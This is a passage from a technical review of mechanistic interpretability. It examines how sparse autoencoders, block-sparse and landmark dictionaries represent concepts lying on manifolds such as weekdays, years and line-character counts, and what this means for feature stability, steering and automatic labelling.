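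When reconstructions captured 80 per cent of the variance, which was enough for classifying and segmenting images, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with two to four atoms per block. The best size for the vanilla version was one to three atoms, so in some settings single atoms did as well as any block. Fel and colleagues note that description length changes little near the best sizes, and they trust the general trend more than any particular size.

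They also conclude that concepts in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average, because the stable rank of a block's code levelled off between two and four even when blocks had 16 atoms. But the stable rank mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance. The effective rank, another of their measures, was about ten for blocks of 16 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The extra dimensions could be finer detail of the same concept or parts of other concepts, so three is not a reliable guide to block size.

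Two further comparisons favour blocks, but neither treats blocks and single atoms equally. The best single block identified an ImageNet class, such as a breed of dog, more accurately than the best single atom. However, the test used the class labels to choose the best direction inside each block, whereas a single atom has only one direction. Maps of where blocks are active in an image were also about five times smoother with four atoms per block than with one, at $k = 64$. The norm of a block combines several coefficients, which may account for some of the smoothness.

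In rendered scenes of twelve objects, Fel and colleagues also found a block that follows the amount of sunlight on an object and another that follows its shadow. The norm of the sunlight block matched the true brightness as the sun moved. But brightness is a single number, so the match does not by itself require a unit with several dimensions.

### Landmarks instead of directions

A dictionary can also consist of points. SpaDE, an encoder by Hindupur and colleagues, reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of landmark points $P_j$.

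Landmarks work well for a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues define simplicial capture at precision $\varepsilon$ to mean that every active landmark lies within $\varepsilon$ of the manifold and every point of the manifold has an active landmark within $\varepsilon$. On a circle of radius 1, 32 evenly spaced landmarks achieve a precision of 0.1. If the landmarks are dense enough, linking nearby ones recovers the manifold's shape, including any loops.

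The difficulty begins when two concepts are active together. Suppose every activation is the sum of a year $m_1$ and a weekday $m_2$, whose manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1$ and $\mathcal{M}_2$ lie in perpendicular subspaces. Landmarks that cover these sums have the form

$$P_j = m_1 + m_2 + r, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

To see how close $P_j$ can be to a year alone, subtract any year $m_1'$ and project the difference onto the weekday subspace. Both years vanish in the projection, which leaves the weekday and part of the small error. Projection never lengthens a vector, so

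$$\lVert P_j - m_1'\rVert \ge \lVert m_2\rVert - \varepsilon .$$

Every day on the weekday circle used above has length 1.73, so at a precision of 0.1, each landmark is at least 1.63 away from every year. Because every landmark also contains a weekday, no landmark represents a year alone, and no selection of landmarks isolates the years.

The lemma assumes that both concepts are always present. If some activations contained only a year, landmarks could lie on the curve of years. This exception is unlikely to help in a language model, where a token usually involves many concepts at once. The landmarks still contain the information about years, since projecting them onto the year subspace would place them within $\varepsilon$ of the years, but a researcher would have to know that subspace already.

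Bhalla and colleagues also give a less convincing argument, based on the midpoint between two landmarks. This midpoint combines a point on a chord of one manifold with a point on a chord of the other, and chords generally lie off the manifolds. But sums of directions can also produce points on chords, so this property does not distinguish the two kinds of dictionary. As a remedy, they suggest dividing the coefficients into groups that each add up to 1, so that weekdays and years could have separate landmarks.

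A mixture of factor analysers has the same limitation even though its units have several dimensions. It assigns each activation to one of many regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, and averages over regions when the assignment is uncertain. In Fel and colleagues' artificial test, it scored 0.38. Adding the contributions of the same subspaces instead raised the score to 0.88, so the low score came mostly from choosing between concepts that were present together.

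### Grouped inputs and quadratic units

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) use a similar penalty for a different purpose in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. They study models that map images and text, or audio and text, into a shared space. Standard autoencoders for these spaces often learn atoms that respond to only one type of input, even when an image and its caption have similar embeddings.

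Their autoencoder encodes both members of a pair, giving codes $z$ and $w$, and adds the penalty

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2} .$$

If the image and the caption each use one atom with a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 2 for different atoms and 1.41 for the same atom. Together with random masking, the lower penalty for sharing encourages each image and its caption to use the same atoms. Kaushik and colleagues report more atoms that respond to both images and text, fewer dead atoms and better results on tasks that connect the two. Each unit is still a single direction, because the penalty groups inputs rather than atoms.

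The same penalty could in principle discourage tiling if each group contained points from one manifold. For a group of all seven days of the week, the penalty is 12.1 with one atom per day and 7.9 with the three spanning atoms. But for a group of only Monday and Tuesday, the penalty is still slightly lower with separate atoms, at 3.5 against 3.7. The method would therefore need large groups, and someone would have to know in advance which inputs belong together.

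Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change the function that each unit computes. A bilinear unit multiplies two linear functions of the activation, so its output is quadratic, and sums of such products can describe curved surfaces. Let $u$ and $v$ be the coordinates in the plane of the weekday circle and $w$ the coordinate along its offset. Then

$$u^2 + v^2 - \tfrac12 w^2 = 0$$

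for every weekday, however strong the signal is. One quadratic function can thus describe the whole cone of weekdays. It doesn't identify the day, but the products $uw$ and $vw$ do, since they vary as the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

### Evidence from language models

The evidence for block-sparse featurisers comes mainly from vision. Fel and colleagues mention related methods for language models, including SMixAE, whose units are small groups of coefficients. SMixAE scored 0.71 in their test on artificial data, and 0.85 after they allowed negative coefficients and selected blocks by norm. Scores on artificial data are little evidence of how either version would represent weekdays in a language model.

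Bhalla and colleagues found that the mixture of factor analysers explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, even less than SpaDE. Every direction-based autoencoder explained at least 84 per cent. This fits the argument that a language model's activations are sums of several concepts.

Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks can transfer directly to language. They expect hierarchical, temporal or overlapping structure to need other kinds of unit. The tree of places in Llama-3.1-8B may be an example, because a flat block can contain the tree's points but does not represent its branching.

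The results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) give a reason to keep single directions. The paper assumes that representations are sparse sums of fixed directions and proves that, under certain conditions, this description is unique. No exact dictionary can use fewer active atoms per input, and an exact dictionary with fewer atoms in total needs at least twice as many active atoms on some inputs. The paper also proves that larger dictionaries should recover more of the common directions instead of replacing them.

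The tests covered two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. In dictionaries of about 4,000 atoms, about 70 per cent of the atoms had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their atoms. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. These results are evidence against the view that atoms are mostly arbitrary and keep splitting.

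The uniqueness theorem and matches between dictionaries are weaker evidence against manifolds. The theorem requires every possible combination of a given number of atoms to occur. The three atoms that span the weekday circle are always active together, and seven atoms for separate days are never active together, so neither code meets this condition. Dictionaries can also match when their atoms each cover a small part of a manifold. If a larger dictionary covers the circle with 14 atoms instead of seven, each old atom has a new one within 13 degrees of it around the circle, and the cosine between the two is at least 0.99. Comparing the inputs that activate the atoms would be a stricter test, because each new atom would cover only about half as much of the circle as an old one.

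## What this means for reading, comparing and steering with features

Researchers usually interpret atoms one at a time, although blocks of atoms are available. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the standard procedure as labeling a feature from the texts on which its coefficient is largest. Researchers then check the label by steering, adding a multiple of the atom to the model's activations and observing the output. Both steps are less informative when the atom is one of several that share a manifold.

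### A feature that fires on "Tuesday"

Suppose the strongest examples of a feature all contain the word "Tuesday". The table shows how the feature would respond to other days under three codes for the weekday circle. The first is the compact code with three perpendicular atoms, rotated so that one peaks on Tuesday. The second has one atom per day. The third is the diluted code with 20 atoms in the circle's plane, where other atoms supply the offset from the origin. Each figure is the feature's coefficient as a percentage of its value on Tuesday, calculated from the geometry.

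| Code | Tuesday | Monday, Wednesday | Sunday, Thursday | Friday, Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, three atoms | 100 | 81 | 39 | 5 |
| Shattering, seven atoms | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dilution, 20 atoms | 100 | 62 | 0 | 0 |

If every text expressed its weekday equally strongly, all the top examples would be Tuesdays under each of the three codes. The codes would differ only in their weaker activations, which a list of top examples leaves out. In practice signal strength varies, so under capture a Monday could appear among the top examples if its signal were at least 23 per cent stronger than a typical Tuesday's. A researcher could easily mistake that Monday for noise.

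Under shattering, the feature is active exactly when the text is about Tuesday. Under dilution, an active feature means the day is Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Under capture, it means only that the text mentions some weekday, and a coefficient at 81 per cent of its peak could mean Monday, Wednesday or a weakly represented Tuesday.

Switching the feature off on a Tuesday text also affects the reconstruction differently in each code. With one atom per day, the weekday disappears. In the diluted code, four fifths of the signal in the circle's plane remains and still points at Tuesday. In the compact code, the other two atoms leave a signal one third as strong that points midway between Friday and Saturday. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same experiment that the feature is essential, is redundant, or represents something else.

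### Separate states and graded quantities

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that weekdays are seven discrete states. If so, a dictionary with one atom per day describes them well, although it leaves out their order.

The same defence is weaker for year features. The overlapping year features in Llama-3.1-8B do not divide the years into separate states, although those that track a year's final digit may reflect something discrete. Nobody has reported sensitivity tests on years like the ones that revealed the weekday states.

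The number of characters since the last line break is a clearer case of a graded quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to read this count from an early layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifiers were typically wrong by about five characters. Counts of 42 and 43 are therefore hard to tell apart at that layer, and a dictionary with one atom per count would add boundaries that do not exist in the activations.

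### How a model decides where to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues studied text with a fixed maximum line width, such as old emails. To continue it correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. They inserted line breaks into ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

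The researchers found ten features for the character count in a dictionary of 10 million. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. Two or three were active at a time. The average activations for each of the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 per cent of its variance. The ten features reconstructed this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature vector.

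This is an orderly form of tiling. Compact capture would need at least six atoms, most of them active at every count. The dictionary uses ten atoms but activates fewer of them on each token than compact capture would. The definitions of shattering and dilution do not fit this case well, because neighbouring features overlap but there is little redundancy.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the features and the curve two descriptions of the same representation. The features were more useful for finding the mechanism. The researchers first looked for it with linear probes and failed because they didn't know which quantities the model kept separate. Features that influenced the prediction of a line break then led them to the character count, the line width and the number of characters remaining.

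The six-dimensional subspace was more useful for interventions. Replacing the part of the activation inside it with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The curve makes it easier to understand how the model compares the character count with the line width. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Each of these heads then responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A description in terms of features would have to list how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. The geometry also explains why the model needs several such heads. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17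 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complication of the feature description a "complexity tax". They could avoid it here because they knew the variable and could compute it for any text. Finding and computing the variable is much harder for a concept such as uncertainty, where features may be the only starting point.

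A linear probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model represents the count along a curve. The curve could not have been detected from that score alone. A single direction can predict a quantity very well while describing only a small part of how the model represents it.

### Differences between training runs

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain three known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders: their features change between training runs, steering with a single feature is often ineffective or brittle, and automatic labels are unreliable. They present these explanations in their introduction but do not test them.

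The first explanation is that a manifold has many equally good bases or tilings, so different starting points lead to different atoms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random initial values. Each autoencoder had 16,384 atoms, of which at most 64 could be active for any input. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

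About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable fraction fell with more training but levelled off near 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens, so longer training alone does not eliminate unstable features.

The individual unstable atoms differed between runs, but together they occupied similar subspaces. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable atoms described another dictionary's unstable atoms almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. This supports the idea that autoencoders divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

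But the region is far larger than a typical concept manifold. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the atoms fill, at 59 to 65 per cent of the activation space, or about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The figure for stable features was about 80 per cent. The region could contain many small manifolds, but the measurement does not show that it does.

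The unstable features also had little effect on the model. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for their lower activity, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mostly concerned spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or "wr", and 39 per cent of them included the word "substring", against 11 per cent for stable features. If manifolds like those for weekdays and years caused most of the instability, many of the unstable features should concern dates and quantities, but the published examples are mainly word fragments.

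The matching rule makes simple circles an even less likely cause. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If two dictionaries each have at least four atoms spaced evenly around a circle centred at the origin, every atom has a match within 45 degrees, however the two sets are rotated, so rotated tilings of such a circle would count as stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the mechanism on artificial data with 80 unrelated directions and 20 directions in a shared plane. Features for the unrelated directions reappeared almost every time, but those for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. By the argument above, evenly spaced tilings of the plane would have matched, so the autoencoders cannot have tiled it evenly. The experiment shows that a shared low-dimensional subspace is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that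 it causes all the instability in real models.

The type of autoencoder also affects stability. Raising the TopK budget from 32 to 80 increased the unstable fraction from 5 to 12 per cent, which fits the finding that larger budgets cause dilution. In L1 autoencoders trained on the same activations, fewer than 1 per cent of the features were unstable, though these autoencoders explained less of the variance. Since the activations were the same, their geometry cannot fully explain the instability.

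The character-count features are a partial counterexample. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges, and they suggest that the start of the line fixes where the first range begins. They did find some splitting, in which three features covered the same range but responded differently to the line width. A closed ring has no starting point, so its tiles might be less reproducible. Weekday tiles may still be reproducible if the seven names fix their positions.

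Dictionaries can also differ because one had too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features had a close one-to-one match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent had one after 50 million, although reconstruction quality was close to the reference's at both sizes. Researchers comparing dictionaries therefore need to rule out insufficient data before they attribute differences to manifolds.

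Ghosh and colleagues prove that features eventually agree as the amount of data grows, provided the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its atoms. An evenly filled ring can violate this condition, because rotating all the atoms that tile it gives an equally good dictionary. In that case, more data would not determine which rotation an autoencoder learns.

### Steering with one feature

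The second explanation is that a single atom pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. Suppose each weekday has its own atom, and a researcher adds the Tuesday atom at its normal strength to a Thursday activation. The sum points toward Wednesday, because its direction is midway between those of Tuesday and Thursday. To get Tuesday, the researcher also has to remove the Thursday atom's contribution.

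In the diluted code, adding the Tuesday atom at its normal strength rotates a Thursday activation by only about 12 degrees in the circle's plane, less than a quarter of the way to Wednesday. Bringing the result within half a day of Tuesday would require a coefficient about 11 times its usual maximum, and the activation would then lie more than twice as far from the centre of the circle as any weekday.

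These calculations show how the problem could arise, but no published experiment seems to compare steering with one autoencoder feature to steering along a manifold for the same concept. Wurgaft and colleagues come closest, but they compare a curve through the average activations with straight lines between those averages. Both paths end at the correct average for the new day, whereas adding one atom leaves the old day in place. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against straight-line interpolation but only indirect evidence about single features.

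Autoencoder features may be better for steering than earlier results suggested. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they steer much better than in earlier tests on AxBench, a steering benchmark, if researchers label them with annotated datasets instead of a language model. Prompting still works somewhat better. So part of the earlier failure came from unsuitable labels rather than from the features.

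The result of steering also depends on how strongly a feature is applied at each token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering at a constant strength often made the model repeat single words, and that reducing the strength from token to token helped. With this adjustment, steering with a single reasoning-related feature improved results on mathematics benchmarks more than steering with the difference between average activations, and the two did equally well on instruction following. A single feature can therefore work for some behaviours, although none of these tests involved a known manifold.

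Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen provide evidence that a group of features can matter even when no single feature in it does. They studied three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one of these features, but when they suppressed all three, it produced grammatical sentences with placeholders instead of content.

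By a strict test, 7 of 72 outputs contained such placeholders when the researchers suppressed the three features together, compared with only 6 of 2,400 when they added random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. The damage therefore depends on the particular directions and not just on the size of the change. This fits a representation spread over several atoms, but the study doesn't show that the three features lie on a common manifold.

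The same study found that standard checks of steered text, which look for repetition or very short output, missed some cases where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Experiments that compare single-feature steering with manifold steering would need a more sensitive measure of text quality, because a feature could otherwise appear to work while the output deteriorates.

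### Automatic labels

The third explanation is that an atom can be interpreted only together with the others on its manifold, so a label for one atom is incomplete or wrong. The most direct evidence comes from T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeated the line-break study in publicly available models. The researchers looked for position features in existing dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many features had a hill-shaped response, such as one in Llama that peaked about 62 characters into the line. In each model, the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line.

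Automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but missed that the features track position. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read examples themselves. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring each feature's activation on text whose line width they controlled.

Tiling may not be the main cause of these failures. A character count is not visible in a short excerpt, so a labelling model would probably also miss it if one atom represented the whole count. But the word "Tuesday" is visible in every top example of a Tuesday atom. If the dictionary has one atom per day, the label "Tuesday" is accurate and omits only the relation to the other days. T-Tech does not report what share of the labels was wrong, or compare them with labels for single atoms that each represent a whole comparable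 quantity.

The choice of examples can make labels more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues tested each label on two of the strongest examples, ten sampled according to how strongly the feature responds, and two random ones. If the sampling is proportional to the coefficient and all seven days are equally common, about 71 per cent of the weekday texts sampled for the three-atom code would mention a day other than Tuesday, so the label "Tuesday" would do badly. For the seven-atom code, all of the sampled weekday texts would mention Tuesday.

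A feature can have a high-scoring label without reflecting something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some features still received high-scoring labels. Very few of these autoencoders' features reappeared between runs. It is therefore useful to check stability and label quality separately, although neither check shows whether several atoms share a manifold.

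A label that describes when a feature is active at ordinary strengths can also fail to predict the effect of steering it at higher ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature whose strongest examples suggested that it represented the model's statements that it is only an AI. Increasing its coefficient eventually reduced such statements from 87.5 per cent of answers to none, and some answers took on a reflective, philosophical tone. Much of the text at these higher coefficients was less coherent, so the new tone is weak evidence that the feature has a second meaning.

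### Counting features and finding them absent

The number of atoms related to a concept is a poor measure of how finely a model represents it. The number also depends on the dictionary size, the budget and, if the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues is right, how common the concept is in the training text. If two models have different numbers of weekday features, the difference could therefore come from the autoencoders or the training text rather than the models.

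It is better to compare the subspaces that the atoms span. The three weekday codes in the table use different numbers of atoms but span the same three dimensions, counting the offset from the origin. The number of dimensions doesn't give the number of concepts either, because three dimensions could hold one weekday circle or three unrelated features. Telling these cases apart requires a test such as the separability index.

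When a concept lies on a manifold, the lack of a feature with the right label is also weaker evidence that the concept is absent. The seven-atom dictionary has no feature for "day of the week", and the three-atom dictionary has none that responds only to Tuesday, yet both represent every weekday exactly. A search for one feature whose activation rises steadily with the character count would miss the ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found.

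A stronger test is to train one classifier to identify the weekday from the original activations and another to identify it from the autoencoder's full reconstructions. If only the first works, the dictionary has lost the information. If both work, the dictionary has kept it, even if it appears in no single feature's label. If neither works, the layer may not represent the weekday, or the classifier may be unsuitable. For example, a classifier with one output per day can separate seven points on a circle, but one that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 along a single direction may fail.

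If a researcher switches off the only feature labeled "Tuesday" and the model's answers do not change, the model may still use the weekday. In the diluted code, most of the signal remains after that feature is off. Removing the whole weekday subspace would be a stronger test, if the researcher also checks whether other concepts share it.
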